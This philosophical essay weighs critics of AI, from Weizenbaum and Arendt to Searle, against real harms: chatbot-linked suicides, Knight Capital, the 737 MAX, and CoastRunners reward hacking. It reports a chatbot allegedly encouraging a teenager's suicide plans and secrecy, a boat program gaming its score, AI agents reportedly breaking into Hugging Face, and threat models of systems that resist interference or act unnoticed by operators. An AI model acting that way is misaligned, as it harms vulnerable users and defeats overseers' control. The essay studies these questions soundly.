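Weizenbaum responded with his book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). He argued that calculation is a way of finding an answer once someone has settled what to aim at and what counts as success, while judgement includes settling those questions. He distinguished in the same way between deciding, which a program can do, and choosing, which he thought only a person can do.

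One of Weizenbaum's examples came from the Vietnam War. According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide about his book of the same name, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing. They felt that moral opposition was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. They may have reasoned very well about means, but they did not question the purpose of the bombing. Weizenbaum called reasoning only about means "instrumental reason", and he complained of its imperialism, meaning that it was crowding out every other kind of reasoning.

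In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quotes his own statement that he sees no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argues that because a computer would learn about the world through experiences unlike a human being's, its intelligence would always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs. A judge who sentences a father for stealing food has been a child and has probably been hungry, and Weizenbaum thought that no amount of information would make up for a computer's lack of such a life.

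Weizenbaum concluded that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, says the book is about the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man* adds that Weizenbaum thought some kinds of research should not be done.

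Weizenbaum's conclusion is about what people ought to do, and he did not want it to depend on what machines can do. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself an obscenity, because anyone who asks it assumes that a machine with the right information would be fit to judge.

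He therefore needed a reason to keep out a machine that did the job well, and he gave one in his reply to McCarthy. Many surgeons, he wrote, come to see patients as objects to cut and sew, and eventually see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that computer therapy would necessarily lead patients to see themselves as objects. It might "cure" people only in the sense that a lobotomy, which severs connections in the front of the brain, "cures" certain mental disorders.

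That is a prediction about patients, and he offered no evidence for it. His own users seem to be evidence against it, since they treated the program as a person rather than themselves as machines. He could reply that the first habit leads to the second, as Dijkstra also thought. But he said "necessarily", so some patients finishing computer therapy with their self-respect intact would be enough to refute him.

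The book's worry about programs that nobody understands has aged better. Weizenbaum described large programs that many people had patched over many years until nobody understood them, though organisations still relied on them. If such a program helps to send someone to prison, the prisoner cannot get an explanation from the machine or the officials. This objection does not depend on whether the machine can think, and it would apply even if the program's verdicts were usually right.

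### Heidegger on calculative thinking

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger had drawn a similar distinction in a 1955 address. In *Discourse on Thinking*, he says that in "calculative thinking" people take conditions as given and reckon with them to serve some purpose. This need not involve numbers or a computer, so a couple planning a kitchen are calculating in this sense. In "meditative thinking", people consider the meaning of what is going on. Heidegger thought that people need both kinds, and that anyone can meditate by attending to whatever concerns them here and now.

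He gave the example of a group of Nobel Prize winners who had declared that science is a road to a happier human life. He said they had declared this without reflecting on the atomic age. They had forgotten to ask what had made modern technology possible, which he thought was a view of nature as "a gigantic gasoline station".

Heidegger considered the absence of thought dangerous because it is a loss in human beings. Technology could dazzle people so much that calculation became the only kind of thinking they practised, and they would then have thrown away their nature as meditating beings. He called this a "far greater danger" than a third world war. It could happen without any machine malfunctioning or attacking anyone, and while people remained healthy and prosperous.

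That ranking is hard to accept, because a war that killed everyone would also end meditation. The claim is also hard to test. Heidegger said that people in flight from thinking will deny that they are fleeing, so he could treat a denial as further evidence. Still, a person can lose an ability without noticing, particularly if noticing is part of the ability.

Heidegger's remedy was milder than Weizenbaum's. He thought it foolish to attack technology blindly, and he recommended a "releasement toward things", which means using devices while remaining free to let go of them at any time. This doesn't rule out giving any particular task to a computer. Someone could accept a computer's advice about a diagnosis or a prison sentence, provided that she could still put it aside. But the evidence of automation bias suggests that many busy people don't put such advice aside.

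### Arendt on know-how and thoughtlessness

Hannah Arendt had been Heidegger's student, but she was more interested in politics and in what people do to one another. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) begins with the launch of the first satellite, then describes how scientists could express their discoveries in formulas and prove them by building things that worked, but could no longer explain them in ordinary speech. This mattered to Arendt because people make sense of what they do by talking about it. If know-how and thought became permanently separated, she wrote, we would need machines to do our thinking and speaking. We would become slaves "not so much of our machines as of our know-how", at the mercy of any gadget that was technically possible, however murderous.

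Later in the book, Arendt took up the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that reason is reckoning, or working out consequences. She argued that if computers can reckon faster than people, this proves only that reckoning was never the highest human capacity. Turing declined to offer this kind of comfort in his 1951 broadcast, and it lasts only while there is still something machines can't do.

Arendt defined thoughtlessness as heedless recklessness, hopeless confusion, or the complacent repetition of "truths" that have become empty. In 1961 she attended the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Public Seminar's *Arendt, Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (2015) quotes her verdict that "sheer thoughtlessness" had predisposed him to become one of the greatest criminals of the period. She added that this was by no means the same as stupidity. Arranging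 trains across a continent at war took a good deal of calculation, but in her view Eichmann did not stop to consider what he was doing, so nothing in his own mind restrained him.

Arendt, like Heidegger, was concerned with people's failure to think. Heidegger saw thoughtless people as the victims, while Arendt argued that they can help to kill others without much malice, because an organisation supplies the means and the stock phrases. Of the three, only Weizenbaum began with what the machine lacks, though he feared that computer therapy would lead patients to think less of themselves. On Arendt's account, a computer that recommends whom to deport is dangerous mainly because an official approves its list without thinking about it, and a better computer would not change that.

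Historians have challenged Arendt's account of Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth drew on papers and recordings from his years in Argentina to argue that he was a convinced antisemite who played the dull bureaucrat in court. If she is right, Eichmann had thought about what he was doing and approved of it. Arendt's explanation may still fit many of the clerks under him, but her main example no longer supports it.

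Heidegger is another difficulty, because he thought deeply and still joined the Nazi party in 1933. Formosa, in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises*, asks how thoughtfulness in Heidegger's case and thoughtlessness in Eichmann's could both lead to involvement with the Nazis, though to very different extents. Arendt's own claim was cautious. Assy (1998), in *Eichmann, the Banality of Evil, and Thinking in Arendt's Thought*, quotes her asking whether the habit of examining whatever happens could "condition" people against evildoing. Heidegger's career suggests that this habit is not enough to prevent it.

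### McCarthy's reply

In a draft of his long, critical review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He also thought that the book's complaints about analysing living things into interacting parts would, if taken literally, rule out medicine and experimental biology.

The two men then exchanged replies, and McCarthy made some of his best points in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976). He preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people at all, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. If a treatment leaves patients feeling like objects, that would count as a bad result in a proper test, and a separate rule against machines would be unnecessary.

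He similarly argued that if the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies with the assumptions and not with rationality. This seems right, but it supports much of Weizenbaum's case. People have to question the purpose that a program's owners have given it, because the program doesn't, and Weizenbaum worried that they were losing the habit of doing so.

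McCarthy also answered the claim that computers must remain alien. He wrote that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's, although their experience is very different. Their example shows that limited sensory input can be enough for a human being, but it is weaker evidence about computers. A deaf and blind child still gets hungry and has people who look after her, and Weizenbaum could say that these are the experiences that matter.

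McCarthy was more cautious about computer therapy than Weizenbaum made him sound. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature and knew of no candidate he would support, but he rejected the idea that such work is obscene in itself. He asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure of avoiding obscenity, and feared that people would use the idea to take control of research. He proposed debating whether it is immoral to try to write such a program if the researchers take medicine's usual precautions for testing efficacy and side effects.

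### The record of human judgement

Weizenbaum compared computers with a wise judge and an attentive therapist, but many judges and therapists lack those qualities. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians did substantially better in only a small minority.

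This evidence is about prediction, and Weizenbaum could accept all of it. A formula may estimate the chance that a prisoner will commit another crime better than a parole board can. But people still have to decide how high that chance must be before the state may keep him locked up, and they have to answer for that decision if they get it wrong.

But much of what experts call judgement is prediction. A psychiatrist who decides whether to send a patient home is partly predicting what the patient will do that night. If a program predicts this better, excluding it to protect human dignity may lead to more deaths, and Weizenbaum's rule sets no limit on how many are acceptable. The evidence therefore supports dividing such tasks between people and computers more than it supports keeping computers out of them.

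### Whether language models calculate

The word "calculation" fits ELIZA perfectly, because anyone can trace its replies to rules that Weizenbaum wrote. It fits a large language model less well. Everything the model does is arithmetic, but no programmer wrote a rule for what to say to someone whose mother has just died. Its training text includes letters of condolence, court judgments and transcripts of therapy, so the judgements of many people have shaped the arithmetic.

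Some critics think this changes little, including Emily Bender and her co-authors, whose 2021 paper called language models "stochastic parrots". Lim (2026), in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares*, explains that a program can calculate that "thank" is very probably followed by "you", and concludes that such systems have only a semblance of intelligence. The example is accurate but too simple, because predicting the next word of a sound reply to a frightened patient takes more than knowing common phrases, even if the model does it by the same kind of calculation.

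Weizenbaum's argument didn't depend on the rules being simple. He said that a computer's knowledge would come from a different kind of experience from ours, which is still true of a model that has processed a million accounts of grief but has never lost anyone. But the resulting intelligence is far less alien than he expected, at least in conversation. A model might still be calculating in Heidegger's sense, however human it sounds, because he defined calculation by its relation to given purposes rather than by its method. For the same reason, his distinction doesn't separate people from machines.

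### Deaths and lawsuits

The psychiatrists' 1966 proposal has partly been realized without anyone deciding on it, since many people now talk to general-purpose chatbots about their troubles. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, which makes this more than a million people a week.

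Several families have blamed chatbots for deaths. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him with his plans and encouraged him to keep them from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

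A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a settlement does not establish who was at fault. Chatbots have so many distressed users that some would have killed themselves whatever a chatbot wrote. But the court papers quote long passages of conversation, and in the Raine case these describe a boy who confided in ChatGPT. Weizenbaum saw something similar in 1966, but today's chatbots are far more fluent than ELIZA, and some of their users have been children in danger.

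The lack of understanding may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That sounds like a malfunction, which better engineering might reduce without making the system understand death. Weizenbaum's case is stronger on trust. A friend who had heard the same things might have called the boy's parents, and a user who feels understood may forget that the chatbot won't. Lim argues that treating AI systems as humanlike puts vulnerable people's lives at risk for this sort of reason. Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, according to a caption in her article.

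### The Therabot trial

In a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on a generative language model. Their program, Therabot, had been further trained on therapeutic conversations that experts had helped to write. The 210 adults in the trial had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

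Among participants with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Researchers often express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary, and conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The effects after four and eight weeks were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms. Participants used the program for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

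These are good results, but a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing and any regular attention might have helped them. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or the program had given an improper reply. A trial with 106 users could not have detected a harm that occurs in one user in ten thousand, although at ChatGPT's scale such a harm would affect tens of thousands of people.

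The trial is roughly the test McCarthy had asked for, covering efficacy and side effects with medical precautions. It counts against Weizenbaum's view that a machine could not "cure" people in any reasonable sense. It does not settle whether his fear about self-image was justified, because the researchers did not measure whether participants came to think of themselves as objects. The two men would surely also have disagreed about the ratings of the bond, which McCarthy could have taken as a sign that the treatment worked and Weizenbaum as a measure of the ELIZA effect.

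Weizenbaum also wrote in 1966 that one of ELIZA's main objectives had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a more useful successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that the user could correct them. With Therabot, staff did some of this work instead of the program. A commercial chatbot that tells a lonely teenager it understands exactly how he feels is still concealing its lack of understanding, as ELIZA did.

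## Harm from a trading program and a flight control system

The software that sent out share orders for the broker Knight Capital and the software that adjusted the tail of the Boeing 737 MAX both did great damage that nobody intended. Nobody argues about how much these programs understood, as people do about ELIZA and modern chatbots. They are therefore a fair test of the claim, which Levine attributes to Searle, that computers pose no danger unless people misuse them.

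### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated what went wrong at the firm on 1 August that year and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

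The program at fault, SMARS, took in customers' "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders to send to exchanges. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, for example, SMARS might buy them in twenty lots. In an old part of the program, called Power Peg, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, activating Power Peg would start a stream of orders with nothing to end it.

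In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused an old "flag", a yes-or-no marker on each order. "Yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code. Technicians began installing that code on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July, but one technician missed a server, where "yes" would still activate Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

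One of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". They could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders in rapid sequence, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved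 by more than 10%.

Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Nothing in the program detected that anyone was trying to stop it, though someone watching only the trades might have thought it was fighting back.

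Published figures for the loss differ because they date from different times and cover slightly different things. The next day, Knight Capital (2012) announced a pre-tax loss of about $440 million from trading out of the unwanted positions. In its third-quarter results, the company reported $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees, a total of $461.1 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* describes the $440 million as an earlier estimate. Knight did not explain in the results why the trading losses had grown by $17.6 million. The SEC's figure of over $460 million matches the later total, although in its order the SEC attributed the whole sum to the positions.

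Knight survived by raising $400 million from investors within a week and merged with another trading firm the following year. It also agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' market access.

SMARS is a good example of Weizenbaum's worry about much-patched programs, but it does not fit Searle's claim well, because nobody at Knight was using the program to hurt anyone. If Knight's carelessness counted as misuse, as a defender of Searle could argue, then so would almost every accident with a machine, and the claim would no longer have anything to do with whether machines think.

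### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It was meant to improve the plane's handling in an unusual situation, when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle. If this angle, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. When the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

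The plane had two sensors for this angle, one on each side near the front, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with electric switches on their control wheels, and using the switches also reset it. If the measured angle was still too steep five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The design was based on the assumption that pilots would use the switches to bring the plane fully back into balance.

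A 737 pilot who pulls back on the control column normally stops any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing also disabled this older safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to lower the nose even when the pilot was pulling back.

With a working sensor, the nose comes down, the measured angle falls, and MCAS returns the stabiliser to where it was. On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The reading could now be high enough to trigger MCAS when the plane was flying level, and could stay that high after the nose had gone down.

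The crew who flew the plane to Jakarta that night were the first to have the problem. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose until they used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely but left this out of their report on the flight.

The next morning the plane took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610 and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In its log, KNKT attributes 25 activations to MCAS in the last six and a half minutes. The captain used his switches after nearly every one, and by the times in the log, MCAS usually started again five seconds after he let go. This kept the plane near 5,000 feet for about five minutes. Then he asked the first officer to take over, without telling him how much correction the plane needed. The first officer's corrections were briefer, and the stabiliser moved almost all the way to its nose-down limit. Near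 the end the first officer was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds while the plane fell at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

The pilots had little chance of working out what was happening, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. An alert should have warned them that the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing's software enabled it only on planes with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT found the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, but it also attributed the crash partly to the airline's maintenance and the way the two pilots worked together.

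On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Again the left sensor gave a false reading soon after take-off. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew found it increasingly difficult to oppose MCAS and eventually could not. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, counts 346 deaths in the two crashes and also records the death of a diver who was recovering bodies from the first.

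The committee's report describes the Ethiopian pilots' last minutes as a "battle", which is how it must have felt from the cockpit, but only the pilots were fighting. KNKT lists the inputs MCAS used: whether the plane was in the air, the position of the flaps, the angle of attack, how fast the nose was rising or falling, and the airspeed. None of these measures what a person is trying to do. The signal from the pilots' switches reset MCAS, and an electrical fault that produced the same signal would have reset it too.

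MCAS therefore repeatedly opposed human correction without thinking in any of the senses at issue, because it followed a rule that a programmer could write in a few lines. Boeing repaired the system by changing the rule. It said that MCAS would now act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could overcome with the control column.

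This is weaker evidence about advanced AI than it may seem. Some of Searle's critics argue that a capable optimiser would resist interference because it would stop the optimiser from reaching its objective. MCAS did not resist when the crew flying from Denpasar used the cut-out switches. It had no way to bypass them and did not search for one.

### The boat race

Power Peg and MCAS did harm because something was broken or missing. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that did the wrong thing without any such fault. It had learnt to play *CoastRunners*, a motorboat racing video game.

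The program learnt by trial and error, with the game's score as its reward, much as Turing had suggested a "child machine" might. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that a program that scored highly would also race well.

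The program found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat had hit them. It steered in a wide circle, timed to hit the targets again as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

The episode harmed no one and is now a standard example of reward hacking. It helps distinguish a machine that fails from one that pursues the wrong objective, because the two need different repairs. At Knight, a technician needed to copy a file to the eighth server. On the Lion Air plane, a mechanic needed to fit a sensor that read correctly. The boat program had no fault of this kind and was very good at getting points, so its designers had to change what they rewarded.

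The two kinds of trouble also respond differently to better technology. A more accurate sensor would have saved Lion Air's passengers, but a more skilful boat program would have circled the lagoon more efficiently and been even less likely to finish the race. People who worry about harm by goal pursuit mean this when they say that greater capability may make matters worse. If the designers had removed those three targets and retrained the program, the training would have favoured the next-best way of collecting points, which might not have included finishing.

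MCAS is harder to classify as a malfunction than Power Peg. Its sensor was faulty, but the software followed its instructions exactly, and KNKT blamed both the sensor and the instructions. MCAS still belongs with malfunctions because engineers had written down the one thing it could do. By contrast, no one had told the boat to circle in a lagoon; the training procedure selected that behaviour from many possible ones because it scored well.

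"Pursuing an objective" may overstate what the boat did. By the time it was circling, the program was probably repeating responses that had worked before, without looking ahead. It only partly meets Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of "wanting", since it steered reliably towards points but showed little sign of adapting to new obstacles. But reward hacking does not depend on how sophisticated the program is, and it has since appeared in far more capable systems, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

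### The objection that all machinery is dangerous

A sceptic can accept everything so far and be unimpressed. When the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, they killed more than 1,100 people, about three times as many as the two 737 MAX crashes, yet nobody concluded that boilers might one day take over. On this view, the trading program and the flight software were dangerous in the same way as boilers and call for the same remedies, such as inspections, better design and penalties for careless owners, which is largely what the SEC and KNKT asked for.

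The Knight Capital and 737 MAX cases show that a machine can do serious harm without thinking and without anyone misusing it. They also show that software with no motive can keep undoing what people do. But the sceptic is right that, on their own, these cases support only a warning about poor engineering. Searle was talking about a machine that turns on people of its own accord, and a crash caused by a bad sensor does not show that this is possible.

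These programs would have needed a model of people to be dangerous in the further way, and neither had one. MCAS could not predict that a pilot would reach for the cut-out switches, and Power Peg could not hide its trades from Knight's staff, because nothing in either program represented a person who might object. A system that could predict its operators' reactions could choose an action because they would not notice it.

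The two systems also could not plan around obstacles, which chess programs can do, at least within a game. Once the crew flying from Denpasar had disconnected the motor, MCAS could no longer affect the flight.

Finally, these systems could not act in new settings. MCAS could move one part of one type of aircraft, and SMARS could send orders to exchanges. The boat program would have been useless at a different game, and perhaps even on a redrawn course. This limited what they could do wrong and made them easier to stop. An agent that can write programs and use a command line can take a much wider range of actions, including some its developers never considered.

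Developers are deliberately giving software the ability to anticipate what people want, get past difficulties and cope with unfamiliar tasks, because these abilities make an assistant more useful. Improving a boiler does not give it any of them. Engineers can test for all three by observing what the system does, without first settling whether it feels or understands anything. Someone who thinks such a system would still be no more than a boiler has to argue either that at least one of these abilities requires real thought or that a machine could have all three and still pose no new kind of danger.

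## John Searle's review of "Superintelligence" and the replies

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted that a computer might in principle do everything a person does, but he denied that it could turn on people of its own accord. He made his case in "What Your Computer Can't Know", an October 2014 essay in The New York Review of Books that reviewed a new book by Luciano Floridi and *Superintelligence*, also new, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people might destroy humanity.

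Searle's argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent computer that set out on its own to destroy us would need a real motive.
2. Nothing has a real motive unless it is conscious.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
4. So a superintelligent computer would have no real motive to destroy us.
5. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves.

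Most of Searle's critics on AI risk grant, at least for the sake of argument, that computers are not conscious, but they object to what he concluded from it.

### The Chinese room

Searle had argued since *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that programs do not produce minds. That paper discussed a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that it literally understood the story.

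Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. Rules in English tell him how to match the symbols in one batch with those in another by their shapes alone, and which symbols to pass back out. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he passes out answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, even though he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger, or even that it is a story.

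Searle concluded that Schank's computer also understood nothing, since it had nothing that he lacked in the room. A program handles symbols by their form, which philosophers call syntax, as distinct from their meaning, or semantics. Searle later called it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is not enough for semantics.

Searle thought that a machine could have a mind, since brains are machines and they think. In his view the brain's physics and chemistry produce understanding, and a man-made device with the same causal powers would understand too. He denied only that running the right program is enough for understanding. In 2014 he compared the brain with the heart, in a passage that New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) quotes at length. A computer model of a heart can help engineers but doesn't pump blood, while an artificial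 heart pumps blood even though it contains no muscle.

### Replies to the Chinese room

Searle's 1980 paper lists the replies he had heard and the universities where he heard them. According to the systems reply, from Berkeley, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and still not understand Chinese. He thought that only someone in the grip of an ideology would find the systems reply plausible. But his answer assumes that any understanding that arose from this work would be his, and that he would notice it. It is hard to be confident about that, because nobody has ever memorised a program that could hold a conversation.

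The robot reply, from Yale, puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to actual hamburgers. Searle imagined himself inside the robot, still matching shapes and unaware that some of them came from a camera. The brain simulator reply supposes that the program copies the firing of the nerve cells in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the nerve cells with water pipes and valves and asked where the understanding was in the plumbing. He agreed that people would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person and they knew nothing about its insides, but he thought they would stop once they learnt that a program explained its behaviour.

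Some people replied, as Turing had to Jefferson, that we also judge other people by their behaviour. Searle answered that he was asking what he means when he says that other people understand things, not how he knows that they do.

The last reply was that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has. Searle had no objection to this, so his review is only partly reassuring. On his account, an artificial brain that reproduced those powers, as an artificial heart reproduces the heart's pumping, could have real malice.

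Searle's Chinese room paper is mainly about understanding, while his 2014 review is about consciousness. Searle tended to treat the two together, and in an interview with Almond (2009) he took "thinking" to mean conscious thought. But someone could agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese and still suspect that some computers feel something. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, notes that scientists have many conflicting theories of consciousness. Some rule it out for ordinary computer hardware, while others allow it for the right kind of computation. Searle's claim that programs don't produce consciousness may be true, but it is far from settled.

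### Deep Blue and the pocket calculator

In his review, Searle denied that computers really compute. He wrote that he is literally computing when he adds two and two in his head, but that a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes, which count as computing because conscious people interpret them that way. He called such facts "observer relative". A mountain exists whatever anyone thinks, but a banknote is money only because people treat it as money.

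He took a similar view of Deep Blue. Kasparov knew he was playing chess and could see when a knight was attacking his queen, but Deep Blue was not conscious of anything. Searle concluded that it did not literally play chess, and that it did not beat Kasparov in the sense that Kasparov had beaten Anatoly Karpov.

Kasparov resigned the last game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue after nineteen moves. His position would have been just as hopeless if everyone had agreed that Deep Blue was not playing chess, and perhaps playing a game in the full sense does require knowing that it is a game. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives the example of someone trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush him. He would care more about how good Deep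 Blue was at winning than about whether it met somebody's definition of a chess player.

Searle's distinction also undermines his own conclusion. He accepted that the electrical changes inside a machine are real whatever anyone thinks of them, so their effects must be equally real. Suppose a computer shuts down a power station. If everyone stopped interpreting the computer's activity as computation, then on Searle's view it would no longer be computation, but the station would still be shut down.

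Floridi questioned the distinction in his letter to The New York Review of Books. Whether something is food, he wrote, depends on both the stuff and the animal that eats it, but sand is never food. Similarly, a machine's activity might count as computing partly because of how the machine works, and not only because somebody chooses to see it that way. Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know, and considered them no cleverer than a toaster, but he thought the pressing question was what our surroundings were enabling them to achieve. Searle's published reply attacked Floridi's theory of information and did not address this point.

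### Whether harm needs a real motive

Searle's claim that a real motive requires consciousness needs some adjustment, because people have motives they are not aware of. He accepted this, and in his answer to Floridi he listed the unconscious with the solar system and natural selection as things that do not depend on an observer. His considered view was that an unconscious state belongs to the mind only if it could in principle become conscious. Computers would still have no real motives on this view, if he is right that they cannot be conscious.

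The claim is reasonable when we are assigning blame. In 1987 a Canadian named Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law. Experts testified that he had been sleepwalking, and the jury acquitted him. If the experts were right, he had no murderous motive in Searle's sense, and the court had to consider that in deciding whether he was guilty of murder. Whether it was safe to sleep in the same house as him was a separate question.

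Searle's first step is much weaker. He wrote that if we are worried about a "maliciously motivated" superintelligence, the malice has to be real. That is hard to dispute, but he then concluded that there is no danger of superintelligent computers killing us on their own. This follows only if malice is the only thing that could lead a computer to kill people without being told to, and he did not show that it is. His critics can therefore accept that no computer will ever hate anyone and still reject his conclusion.

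Bostrom had made clear that his argument did not involve malice. MIRI quotes his statement that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia". In a footnote, he added that he was not assuming anything about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality". Contrary to Searle, he thought it could, but he wrote that the question "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". Searle's review mentions neither passage.

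Around the same time, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made the same assumption as Searle. He argued that AI would be a tool and not a threat, because nobody would be able to make it humanlike enough to be malevolent. MIRI answers both men with a comparison to invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction without hating them. Japanese knotweed is a good example, since few people think plants have motives.

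Hibbard also thought Searle had it backwards when he wrote in the review that a machine's behaviour is "irrelevant" if its inner processes are wrong. This objection is a little unfair, because Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and reproducing a mind does require the right processes. But the machine's behaviour is what matters to the people who share a road or an economy with it.

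A defender of Searle might reply that without motives there would be no dangerous behaviour. Levine makes this point in his summary when he says that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs. But a chess program, unlike a table, selects one action over another because of where it would lead, even if the program wants nothing.

### Häggström's z-desires

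Searle answered this too, saying that we design computers to behave *as if* they had a psychology. This suggests that people gave a computer whatever desires it seems to have. Lovelace similarly thought that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

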